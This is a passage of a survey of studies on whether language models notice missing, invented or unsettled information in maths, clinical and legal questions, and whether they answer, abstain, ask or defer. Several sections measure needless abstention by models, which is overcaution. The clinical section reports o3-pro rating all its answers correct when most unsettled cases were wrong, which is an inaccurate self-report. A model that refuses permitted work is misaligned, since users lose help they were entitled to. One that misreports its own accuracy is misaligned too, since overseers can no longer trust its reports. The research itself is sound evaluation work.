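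### Rewarding only the right answer

In August 2026, Tong and colleagues reported a direct test of answer-only training. They converted the rewards described earlier to a scale on which an outright answer scores 0, an abstention 50, and a request for the missing fact 100. The table gives the average scores for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and its accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems.

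| Training | Missing-premise score | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fine-tuning only | 22.81 | 83.7% |
| Then answer-only training | 8.66 | 93.9% |
| Or training that rewards "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.0% |
| Or training that also rewards formulas and requests | 51.73 | 91.5% |

Answer-only training made the model better at solving problems but worse at handling missing premises. The score of a larger Qwen3 model fell further, from 29.20 to 5.29. But both models had first been fine-tuned on the team's own synthetic data, which may have taught them some of the behaviour that answer-only training then removed. Llama 3.1 8B did not have this earlier fine-tuning, and its score rose slightly under answer-only training, from 3.28 to 6.18, though it started too low to fall much.

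A second test helps to explain the fall. Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a different set of unanswerable problems and added a line to the prompt inviting the reply "I don't know". The model abstained on 73% of these problems before answer-only training and 74% after. The trained model could still abstain when the prompt mentioned that option, but otherwise it usually gave an answer.

The recovery to 51.73 put the model only slightly above the 50 it would have scored by abstaining every time. It wasn't refusing everything, though, since it answered 91.5% of ordinary problems correctly. The method that rewards "I don't know", from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), did almost as well on missing premises but was less accurate on solvable problems. Tong and colleagues used the same ranking of responses for the training reward and the test score, which gave their method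 an advantage over one that rewards only abstention.

Adding more incomplete problems to the training data raised the missing-premise score but lowered accuracy on GSM8K. In a shorter experiment, making them 10% of the mixture produced a missing-premise score of 28.28 and 92.5% accuracy on GSM8K. At 50%, the score was 53.19 and the accuracy 82.1%. Some of the drop in accuracy may have come from the model abstaining on problems that had enough information to solve.

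Models without this training did poorly on the same test. The best of those that Tong and colleagues compared, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5, scored 20.07.

### Asking for the right fact

A model that detects missing information may still fail to identify which fact it needs. *QuestBench*, from March 2025, gives models problems that can be solved with one more fact and has them choose a question from a list. Leading models of the time did well on school arithmetic but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They had difficulty even with problems they could solve once the fact was supplied. The missing fact in a word problem is usually a quantity without a number, whereas a logic puzzle may have many unknown facts, and the model has to work out which one would settle the answer, much as a doctor does when choosing a medical test.

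Every *QuestBench* problem lacks a fact, so a model doesn't have to decide whether to ask. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to make that decision, using equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems. If a model reported that an incomplete problem lacked information, it received the missing sentence and could then solve the problem. Each turn of delay halved the reward for noticing the gap, and they penalised models for asking for information about a complete problem.

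The smallest Qwen2.5 model trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, originally detected 4.6% of incomplete GSM8K problems. A warning in the prompt raised this to 45.7%, and the training raised it to 90.8%. The trained model then solved 61.6% of the problems. A model twice the size detected slightly more incomplete problems when trained to imitate good examples than with this training (90.3% compared with 88.0%), but it solved fewer correctly (62.7% compared with 73.5%).

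These results date from April 2026, but the models have at most 3 billion parameters. The models requested help with the phrase "insufficient information", so the training gives little evidence about whether a model can name the fact it needs.

### An absent price and an invented one

All these tests omit a necessary fact. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested what happens when an invented fact takes its place, by adding a clause to GSM8K problems that nothing in the original problem supported. Sometimes the clause was useless, as in "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", and the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. At other times the clause supplied a number, such as a price of $3 for each item, and the same model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42 without comment.

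In a study published in October 2026, Madiraju tested four open models with 2 to 26 billion parameters. When the clause was usable, the share of responses that objected to missing information fell by 8 to 30 percentage points. For the largest model, it fell from 91% to 79% when the clause concerned someone in the problem.

Madiraju concedes that accepting the price can be sensible. People often ask what would follow if something were true, and nobody had told the models to rely only on the original problem. If we accept the $3, the question passes the payphone test because it has just one answer. But this reading doesn't cover every response, because in a version with reading passages, models sometimes claimed that the passage contained the invented fact.

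Madiraju took a worked solution and either deleted an intermediate result or replaced it with a wrong one, which the model could have checked against the problem. When the change came late in the solution, the smallest model still reached the right answer after 98% of deletions but only 35% of substitutions. A model may therefore do well on deletion tests by reacting to missing numbers, without checking the numbers it has. Such a model could miss a wrong weight in a patient's record even if it would have noticed that the weight was missing.

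One apparent remedy was to instruct the smallest model to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before replying, but this lowered its accuracy on answerable problems from 61% to 39%. Kirichenko and colleagues had more success with a prompt that described when to abstain, which increased abstention without many more needless abstentions. The wording of such instructions therefore seems to matter a great deal.

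### Flawed problems from mathematicians

Most test makers deliberately introduce flaws into sound problems. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead collected 99 problems that were flawed by accident. Contributors had submitted them for a difficult mathematics benchmark, and reviewers had rejected them because they contained contradictions, lacked assumptions or had no unique answer. A model got credit only for identifying the flaw.

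No model averaged more than 50% in these results, which date from May 2026. GLM-5, an open model, came first with 49.5%. GPT-5 scored 43.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 41.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.6% and the large Qwen3 model 2.7%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures are not necessarily the current limit.

Skill at solving problems was a poor predictor of skill at finding flaws. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.4% of the benchmark's hardest sound problems, and GLM-5 solved 9.6%. More thinking didn't reliably improve flaw-finding either. With greater effort and a larger token allowance, GPT-OSS-120B solved 29.7% of the hard problems in at least one of three attempts, up from 18.5%, but its success at finding flaws on the same measure fell from 60.6% to 55.6%, a difference of only five problems.

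The score covers only flawed problems, so GLM-5 may lead only because it is more likely to object to any problem, flawed or not. The score also combines missing assumptions with contradictions, which a model might detect in a different way.

### Do models that abstain in mathematics also abstain in medicine?

*AbstentionBench* includes several mathematics sets and MediQ, a set of medical questions. Kirichenko and colleagues made many of the unanswerable questions in both subjects by removing context. Every model in their main comparison abstained on more than half of the unanswerable questions on average across the datasets, yet they report abstention close to zero on MediQ, so a good overall record doesn't guarantee a good one in medicine. Their analysis doesn't establish whether the same models do well in both subjects, because it relates abstention to accuracy within each dataset, not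 abstention in mathematics to abstention in medicine.

The medical score may be low partly because MediQ lists possible answers, which could encourage a model to pick one. The problems from GSM8K don't list answers.

Even a strong correlation would not be evidence of transfer. Training a model to express more caution about everything would probably make it abstain more often in both subjects, without any transfer between them. Similar leftover clues in the wording could also help a model in both. Testing for transfer would require an experiment like the one proposed for medical and law students, using copies of one model instead of students.

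A lack of correlation would not rule out transfer either. If nearly every model scores close to zero on the medical questions, their scores vary too little to show a correlation with anything.

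## Language models on clinical cases with missing information

A language model may diagnose a patient from an incomplete record because it lacks the medical knowledge to recognise what is missing. It may also notice the gap and answer anyway, as reasoning models often do with arithmetic problems that are missing information. Or it may reasonably judge that the known facts are enough, since doctors often treat patients without being certain. Some clinical questions have strict rules that exclude this last possibility.

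### A stroke score with some of the items blank

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, makes strokes more likely. Doctors can estimate the risk with the CHADS2 score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, used this score and 15 others to test whether models know when an incomplete record is sufficient. To check a record, work out the lowest and highest totals that the blank items allow. The record settles the question if

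lowest total ≥ 2 or highest total < 2

The table applies this rule to four patients with atrial fibrillation.

| What the record gives | What is missing | Possible totals | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A previous stroke | Everything else | 2 to 6 | Yes |
| High blood pressure, but no heart failure, diabetes or stroke | Age | 1 to 2 | Cannot tell |
| None of the four conditions | Age | 0 to 1 | No |
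| Age 65 | Everything else | 0 to 5 | Cannot tell |

Counting the blanks doesn't help. The first record lacks four items and is sufficient, while the second lacks one and isn't.

This test repeats the payphone test with a patient's age in place of the opening rate. The score has a fixed threshold, and anyone can check the answer by addition, even though doctors may disagree about how high a risk justifies treatment. So a different but reasonable medical standard can't explain a model's failure here.

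A physician with ten years' experience wrote 94 cases. Of these, 32 were complete, 30 were incomplete but could still be decided, and 32 were missing information needed to decide them. Watanabe and colleagues asked eight models to explain the scores, then tested each model only on the scores it had explained correctly, so ignorance of the rules can't account for the results either. For each case, the model had to choose "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine".

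With complete records, every model got at least 93% right. When the records did not settle the answer, accuracy under the basic prompt ranged from 11% for GPT-5.2 to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick. A second prompt included an instruction to think step by step. A third added a plea to choose "Unable to determine" when unsure, because the user would go to prison if the model made mistakes. The table combines results from the eight models, using counts calculated from the published rates.

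| Prompt | Unsettled cases right | Incomplete but settled cases right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 44% | 89% | 1.07 |
| Step by step | 55% | 90% | 1.41 |
| Step by step, with the plea | 64% | 86% | 1.45 |

The d′ figures are approximate because every error on a settled case is counted as a needless abstention, though some may have been wrong verdicts. They suggest that working step by step made the models better at telling the two kinds of case apart, while the plea mostly made them more likely to abstain.

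Watanabe and colleagues found that models and prompts that did better on unsettled cases tended to do worse on settled ones (a rank correlation of −0.45). Their conclusion that reducing premature answers "inevitably" increases needless abstention is too strong, because Gemini 3 Pro got every settled case right under all three prompts while its accuracy on unsettled cases rose from 43% to 67%.

### Filling in the blanks

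Under the step-by-step prompt, the models made 125 errors, and in 102 of them they had assumed values for missing items. In one case, a 46-year-old man had pancreatitis, an inflamed pancreas. The score for this disease has eight items, and three abnormal items indicate severe disease. The record gave only four of the items, all normal. Gemini 3 Pro listed the four missing blood tests and worked out that three of them would have to be abnormal for the disease to be severe. It then concluded that the disease was not severe, because the known results were reassuring.

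Gemini identified the missing information and calculated what it would take to change the answer, but answered anyway, so this is another instance of the detection-to-abstention gap. Its conclusion may have been the most probable one, but the question required certainty about whether the patient met the criterion, and the record doesn't contain enough information for that.

Another 18 errors came from treating any missing information as enough to make a question unanswerable. In one case, a newborn's record left out muscle tone, one of the items in the Apgar score, which rates a baby's condition just after birth. The other items already added up to 7, which is normal, and muscle tone can only add points. GPT-5.2 replied that it could not determine the answer because one item was missing.

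Some of the assumed values are easier to defend. Doctors often omit illnesses a patient hasn't had from short case notes. If a note about a 65-year-old man with palpitations doesn't mention a stroke, a colleague may reasonably assume he never had one. The prompts didn't specify whether the models should treat unmentioned illnesses as absent. This could excuse some errors about medical history, but not the one in the pancreatitis case, where the model stated that the record lacked the test results.

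Asking the models to check their own work didn't help. Under the basic prompt, o3-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, got 11 of 32 unsettled cases right, but in a separate session it rated all 32 of its answers as correct. Watanabe and colleagues didn't test any doctors because they thought a person should in theory score 100%. However, many practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey got a question wrong even when they had all the numbers.

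The newest models in this study, from late 2025, abstained much more often than those Kirichenko and colleagues tested on MediQ, which almost never did. One likely reason is that every prompt here offered "Unable to determine" as an answer.

### Deleting details from exam questions

Most medical questions have no scoring rule, so someone has to judge whether enough facts remain after some are removed. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built a test called MedAbstain from two collections of multiple-choice questions, one from US licensing exams and the other from a private bank of clinical questions. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, find and delete the details that the correct answer depended on. They gave models the complete and incomplete versions, each with and without an option to abstain.

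Machcha and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by the number of answer options needed for a 90% chance of including the right one. Deleting essential details changed this number less than adding an option to abstain did. They conclude that models become more cautious when abstaining is an option. However, some of the increase may be mechanical, because adding the option gives the model one more answer to count. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did little to improve abstention. Switching on the "thinking" mode of Qwen models slightly reduced it, which agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' findings about reasoning models.

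Human annotators checked a sample of the altered questions and thought abstention was the right response to 77.55% of them, so more than a fifth could still be answered despite losing "essential" details. On this sample, 71.43% of the model's abstentions were right, but it abstained on only 13.16% of the questions where it should have.

These figures give no sign that the model could tell which questions called for abstention, though Machcha and colleagues read them as showing that it rarely abstains needlessly. If it had abstained at random, about 78% of its abstentions would have been right, compared with 71% here. The percentages match a set of 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention. The model would then have abstained on 5 of those 38 (13%) and 2 of the other 11 (18%), a difference that means little on so few questions.

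*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (2026) treats misplaced confidence in a diagnosis and a poor decision about whether to answer as separate faults, because a model can report low confidence and answer anyway if its training favoured responsiveness. The faults also need different remedies, since better confidence estimates won't help a model that doesn't use them when deciding whether to answer. The paper proposes testing for both faults with pairs of answerable and underspecified cases.

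### When the right answer isn't on the list

Some researchers delete the correct answer rather than facts about the patient. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) did this to standard medical exam questions and added the option "I abstain", which they presented as a safety decision with clinical consequences. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options.

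Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, ran a similar test with five models on 500 US licensing questions, half of which had the correct option removed. The models could decline to choose. On the altered questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a wrong option least often (55% of the time) and Claude Opus 4.7 most often (81%). Instructing the models to abstain unless highly confident lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. Results on a set of African medical questions were nearly the same.

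Under this instruction, four of the five models lost only about 1 percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions, which still had a correct option. Grok 3's wrong choices fell the most, from 75% to 29% on the US questions, but it also lost more accuracy on the intact questions. The instruction therefore seems to have made most of the models better at distinguishing questions that have a correct option from those that don't, while at least part of Grok 3's change came from abstaining more often in general.

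These tests measure a slightly different skill from MedAbstain. If a record establishes that a patient has appendicitis but appendicitis isn't among the options, the model has enough information about the patient and only has to reject the options. Students who can't find the right answer usually pick the closest one, because exams reward guessing. Models may have learned the same habit from exam questions in their training data, much as schoolchildren learn to expect that every sum has an answer.

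A test that hides the question and shows only the answer options is a clearer case of missing information, since nobody can diagnose a patient from a list of diseases. It shows that models will answer without any relevant information when given options to choose from, but not whether they would notice one missing blood test in an otherwise full record. That task is harder and closer to what a doctor faces.

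### Deciding, asking or handing over

Multiple-choice tests usually offer one way to decline, but a doctor who isn't ready to diagnose can ask the patient another question or refer the case to someone else. Kirichenko and colleagues took their medical questions from MediQ, which Li, Balachandran and colleagues introduced in 2024 as an interactive test. A model starts with part of a patient's record and can ask for more before it answers. Yang and Wu (2026) recount in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* that simply prompting models to ask questions made their diagnoses worse.

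Yang and Wu distinguished asking for more information from deferring to a clinician. They took 50 patients from a synthetic dataset and showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence about each patient, making 200 records in total. They didn't tell the model how much evidence remained. It could diagnose, ask or defer. If it asked, it chose one item from a list of the hidden evidence, and then had to diagnose or defer.

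The three models disagreed about what to do with 137 of the 200 records. The table shows how often each took each action.

| Model | Decide | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% |

GPT and Gemini declined to diagnose at fairly similar rates, but GPT handed over about a quarter of the records to doctors and Gemini almost none. A test that recorded only whether a model abstained would hide much of this difference, which in a clinic would mean very different workloads for doctors. Some of the difference may come from the settings, because Yang and Wu switched off GPT's reasoning but left the other models' reasoning settings unspecified.

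For half of the complete records, Qwen's response was a request for more information, although the collection had none left to provide. Some of these apparently needless abstentions may be reasonable, because a complete record in this collection can still fit more than one disease, and requesting a further test would then be sensible.

Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked good questions. In 105 cases where it asked for information, they compared the item it chose with one picked at random from the same list. Qwen diagnosed the patient in 68% of cases with its own choice and 57% with the random item. It gave a correct diagnosis in 44% of all 105 cases with its own choice and 38% with the random item, a difference that could be due to chance. When it made a diagnosis, it was right about two-thirds of the time either way. New information may have made Qwen more likely to answer without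 making its answers more reliable, a pattern like that of Oskamp's overconfident clinicians.

Having more ways to decline didn't make Qwen more accurate. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it diagnosed 137 patients' records and got 105 right. When it could also ask questions or defer, it diagnosed 108 and got 78 right. Wrong diagnoses hardly changed (32 and 30), so most of the diagnoses it no longer made had been correct. On complete records, wrong diagnoses fell from 9 to 2, but Qwen asked an impossible question about half of those records and so never diagnosed them.

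The collection gives each patient's disease, but nobody labelled whether the record was sufficient for a diagnosis or whether a doctor should have diagnosed, asked or deferred. Yang and Wu count a diagnosis as premature only if it was wrong and some evidence was still hidden. Their measure therefore excludes a lucky guess from a quarter of the record but can include a careful diagnosis that turns out wrong, if any evidence was still hidden. A better label would need a treatment threshold for each disease.

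### Questions that physicians marked as incomplete

HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations, comes closer to having such labels because physicians marked some questions as lacking context and others as having enough. Handler and colleagues tested the same five models on 861 of these questions, including 181 incomplete questions that seemed low-risk and 180 that might be urgent.

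The models answered 73% (GPT-5.4) to 96% (DeepSeek-R1) of the low-risk questions without seeking clarification, and failed on 5% to 36% of the urgent ones. Handler and colleagues suggest that models respond to signs of danger but not to missing context. However, some of the difference must come from the scoring. A model had to seek clarification to pass a low-risk question, but could pass an urgent one by directing the person to suitable care, even if it had not detected that information was missing.

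A reply could also fail on a low-risk question and still be useful. One patient described recurrent hand tremors with no obvious cause. Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice, then recommended seeing a doctor. This reply scored 0.08 on the physicians' criteria. When the prompt told the model to admit uncertainty, it put the medical visit first, mentioned the causes briefly and explained when to seek emergency care, and the score rose to 0.75. The second reply is safer, but the first did not name one cause and stop, as a premature diagnosis would. The basic prompt used for the first reply had also asked for a "clear, direct" response.

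Handler and colleagues measured needless abstention on 250 questions that physicians had marked as having enough context. The models asked for clarification or sent the person elsewhere only 3.5% of the time. A safer prompt left this rate unchanged and reduced premature answers across all 861 questions by a modest 4 to 8 percentage points.

Physicians identified the questions that lacked information, but language models judged whether the replies were premature. The main judge, GPT-5.4, was also the model with the best results. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, largely agreed with it, though the two models could share a bias that a physician would not have.

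The same study includes 191 hostile prompts, on which the models gave inappropriate guidance 78% of the time. At least one of these prompts tested whether the model would refuse a dangerous instruction, rather than whether it would notice missing information. It described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home. The record contained enough information to show that this was dangerous.

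### People who leave out the important symptom

A researcher who deletes a fact knows that it matters, but patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter and may leave out the important one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They had to name the possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

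When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was less often than participants who didn't use them. Using the models made no clear difference to whether participants chose the right course of action.

Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, either unprompted or when the model asked. One participant had left out a detail on purpose to check the model's suggestions against it.

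Missing information explains only part of the poor results. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they were given the full scenario. Some of that drop came from incomplete messages and some from models misunderstanding what participants wrote. The drop from there to participants' final answers was larger, because they often left out the relevant condition, and under 35% of their answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and participants were poor at choosing between them.

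Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients found a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real participants, and they struggled with different scenarios than people did. This is a problem for tests such as *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, in which a stored record supplies accurate answers to the model's questions. A real patient may misunderstand the question, or say that a headache came on "recently" when the doctor needs to know that it developed within seconds.

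The researchers themselves judged whether a message contained enough information, and only for 30 conversations. They didn't measure needless abstention, such as sending people to a doctor when the model could have answered. The closest evidence is that participants who used a model still tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was, so the models can't have frightened most of them into seeking care. The participants used the models in 2024, and later models may ask more questions. But Handler and colleagues' results, from models tested up to April 2026, suggest that asking was still unusual when nothing in the message seemed urgent.

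Doctors can give a model a fuller history than most patients can, but this doesn't guarantee a better result. In an earlier study that Bean and colleagues describe, physicians who used a model diagnosed only slightly better than those who didn't, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

A wrong diagnosis from a short record does not show that a model failed to notice that information was missing. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the 21 models tested diagnosed better from comprehensive records and produced weak lists of possible diagnoses when information was lacking. Doctors also find diagnosis harder early in a case. To tell whether a model recognised its difficulty, we would need to know whether it presented its list as tentative and said which test to do next.

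### When the experts disagree

In all these studies except *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, someone decided in advance which replies were right. Medical educators use the script concordance test for situations where experts give different answers. Test takers read about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then judge how a new fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the suitability of the treatment. Their score depends on how closely their answers match those of a panel of experts (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*).

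Suppose a doctor suspects a heart attack, then learns that the patient's blood pressure differs between the arms. Does this make a heart attack much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither more nor less likely (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2)? Suppose six of ten experts choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0. The usual scoring method divides the number of experts who chose an answer by the number who chose the most popular answer. So −1 earns 1 mark, −2 earns 3/6, or 0.5, and 0 earns 1/6, or about 0.17. The two positive answers earn nothing.

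McCoy and colleagues collected 750 such questions from ten sources for *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, later published in *NEJM AI* (2025). According to AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, the models often did worse than senior residents because they were overconfident. McCoy told ICT Health, in *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, that advanced models gave too much weight to trivial details and failed to revise their conclusions when the facts changed. Some training meant to make models more helpful had made them more overconfident.

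To judge whether a missing test matters, a model must estimate how much the result would change the diagnosis. A model that overreacts to every new fact would order too many tests, because it would predict that almost any result would move the patient across the treatment threshold. A model that doesn't revise its conclusions would order too few.

But doctors taking the test can't abstain or say that they have too little information. An answer of 0 means that the new fact makes no difference, which is a definite judgment about the evidence. So these questions can't distinguish premature answers from needless abstentions. Answers are also scored by how well they match a panel's, so if the experts mostly choose moderate answers, a model could score well by avoiding −2 and +2 without understanding the cases.

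Experts disagree about treatment as well as diagnosis. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) tested four models on 81 questions that specialists had voted on at a 2025 breast cancer conference because the evidence was ambiguous. It measured how often each model chose the specialists' most popular answer, and whether the models did so more often when the specialists were more united. If 55% of the specialists favour one treatment and 45% another, a model that chooses the first counts as agreeing with them, whether or not it would warn a patient that nearly half the panel would have advised something else.

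## Language models on legal questions with missing facts, missing authority or unsettled law

A legal question may lack a fact, depend on an unsettled rule, or have a settled answer in a statute or precedent that the person answering hasn't found. Researchers have tested fairly directly whether language models recognise missing facts and missing authority. Their experiments on unsettled law mostly measure how often a model's answer changes, rather than whether the model recognises that the law is unsettled.

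### Deciding a benefit claim from half a file

A worker in Colorado earns $35 an hour until the employer permanently cuts the rate to $25. The worker quits within a week. Similar jobs in the area pay $32 to $38. To decide whether the worker can claim unemployment benefits, an official has to settle whether the cut was unreasonable, and whether the worker objected to it and refused the new terms. The file doesn't mention an objection, so the official may need to ask whether there was one.

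Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, built a test from cases like this. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment gave them access to the guidance it uses to train its officials, and they wrote 250 questions about the state's unemployment benefits. In 56% of the questions, they withheld one to four facts needed for a decision.

Four AI systems received the same statutes, regulations and guidance. With a basic prompt, they recognised missing information in an average of only 15% of the incomplete cases. Three of the systems then received detailed instructions to check each legal requirement, assume no unstated facts, and reply "Inconclusive" if critical information was missing. The table shows how often each system responded correctly.

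| System | Complete cases, basic prompt | Incomplete cases, basic prompt | Complete cases, detailed instructions | Incomplete cases, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

The basic prompt called for a "clear determination" and didn't mention that the systems could defer, which probably explains part of the 15%. The systems also deferred more often when more facts were missing. GPT 5.2 deferred on 70% of the cases that lacked four facts, while Claude and NotebookLM deferred on only 7% of those that lacked one.

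The detailed instructions made GPT 5.2 much better on incomplete cases and worse on complete ones, a trade-off like the one in ClinDet-Bench. Gemini lost only 2 percentage points on complete cases and Claude improved on both kinds, although Afane and colleagues treat the trade-off as general. Also asking GPT 5.2 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on complete cases to 87% but lowered it on incomplete ones to 57%.

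Mistakes on incomplete cases could go for or against the claimant. Under the basic prompt, Claude refused benefits in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. A wrongful refusal can leave someone without an income, while a wrongful approval creates a debt that the agency may later try to recover.

Afane and colleagues recount that in 2015 Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud without adequate evidence. The state took money from many people's wages or tax refunds before the errors came to light. At least one woman took her own life after the state assessed $50,000 in penalties against her. The system predated today's language models but had the same fault. Its designers had given it no way to recognise that it had too little information. An agency that alleges fraud normally has to prove it, so missing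 evidence should have counted against the agency.

### What a checklist adds

Automation doesn't have to work this way. Some legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s stopped when a required fact was missing, because specialists had written out every requirement as a step in a decision tree. But the specialists had to translate each provision by hand, and the systems coped badly with changes in the law. Afane and colleagues designed a method called SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists) in which a language model writes the list itself. It works as follows:

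1. A retrieval step copies the relevant passages from the law and guidance word for word, without drawing conclusions.
2. An extraction step turns the passages into a checklist of required elements, considerations and principles from past cases. For the pay cut, the required elements are an unreasonable cut and an objection by the worker.
3. A verification step compares each item with the file. It either marks the item as satisfied and quotes the supporting words, or marks it as unaddressed and judges whether the gap could change the outcome.
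4. A review step checks this work independently and can overrule it. The reviewer might decide, for example, that quitting within a week was enough to show that the worker objected.
5. If no critical gap remains, the system decides the claim. Otherwise it replies "inconclusive" and lists the facts that someone needs to find.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPEC was correct on 89% of both complete and incomplete cases. With the detailed instructions, the same model was correct on 90% of complete cases and 44% of incomplete ones. Accuracy on complete cases barely changed, so the gain came from better distinguishing complete cases from incomplete ones, not from a greater general tendency to abstain.

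Afane and colleagues formally define a gap as any requirement that the facts don't satisfy, and say the system should decide only when there are no gaps. Taken literally, this rule is too strict. If the worker had accepted the lower rate, the claim would fail whether or not the cut was unreasonable, so the file could be sufficient without that information. In practice, SPEC ignores gaps that can't affect the outcome, and it decided 90% of the ineligible cases correctly.

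SPEC accepts any statement in the file that nothing else contradicts, but it never treats an unmentioned fact as false. An omission from these files is weaker evidence that a fact is false than an omission from a doctor's notes, because claimants often don't know which facts matter.

To test which steps mattered, the researchers merged some of them. Accuracy on incomplete cases fell from 89% to 70% when verification and review were combined, to 73% when extraction and verification were combined, and to 75% when all three were done in one pass. Accuracy on complete cases fell by only 4 to 6 points. When the system used fixed instructions instead of writing new ones for each question, it got 83% of incomplete cases right.

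Afane and colleagues conclude that the independent review contributes most. The evidence is weak, since the difference between 70% and 75% is only about seven questions. It is clearer that even the one-pass version did far better than the same model with detailed instructions, which scored 44%. Most of the gain seems to come from making the model write out a list and check it, and the rest from separating the steps.

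### Real files are messier

Afane and colleagues warn that real gaps are messier than deleted facts. A file may contain an ambiguous statement, two conflicting accounts, or a fact whose legal relevance is disputed. Suppose the worker says, "I told my manager it wasn't fair," and the manager says that the worker agreed to the new rate. A checklist can flag this conflict, which SPEC treats as a gap, but it can't determine whom the official should believe. SPEC also has no step for applying the burden of proof if the manager never replies to further questions.

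Incomplete files are also more common in practice than in the test. In an earlier study of unemployment claims, real officials sought more facts in 87% of them. Afane and colleagues infer that SPEC's advantage over other methods would probably be even greater in real use. That is true of the basic prompts but not of GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions. If 87% of cases were incomplete, its overall accuracy would be

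0.87 × 90% + 0.13 × 68% = 87%

compared with 89% for SPEC. A program that always replied "inconclusive" would also score 87%. At that rate, it would be more useful to know whether a system asks for the right facts, and the accuracy scores don't measure this.

### When the right precedent isn't on the list

Lawyers need authority as well as facts, and some now cite cases that a language model has invented or misdescribed. By October 2026, a public database listed 2,203 court matters involving such errors. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support.

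Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models notice when the right authority is missing, using CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the passage attributes to that case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case. Every question also had a sixth option for when none of the holdings fitted.

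In one passage, a court declines to introduce a remedy that looks better in hindsight. When the true holding was removed from the answer options, all six ordinary language models chose a relevant-sounding holding from a different case, about claims and remedies pursued too late.

The six models were inexpensive and set to do little reasoning. Demir compared them with four decision models, a kind introduced in September 2026 that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows five of the ten models, with d′ calculated from the published rates.

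| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% | 1.16 |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 2.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.97 |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct holdings. Its discrimination was only slightly better than that of Claude Haiku, which made more than two and a half times as many wrong picks. The main difference between them was how readily they abstained.

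Both columns are needed to judge how training affected Qwen3-8B. Before any training on this task, the model picked a holding in only 22% of the questions where none was right, but it also abstained on 58% of those with a correct holding (d′ of 0.57). After training on 10,000 labelled examples, it picked a holding in 38% of the first group and abstained on 7% of the second (d′ of 1.76). Counting only wrong picks would make it seem that training had made the model worse.

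Two models can also check each other. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions. Unnecessary reviews, in which a person has to look at a question even though the correct holding was available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation is k times as bad as an unnecessary review, the check is worth having when

9.0k > 9.7

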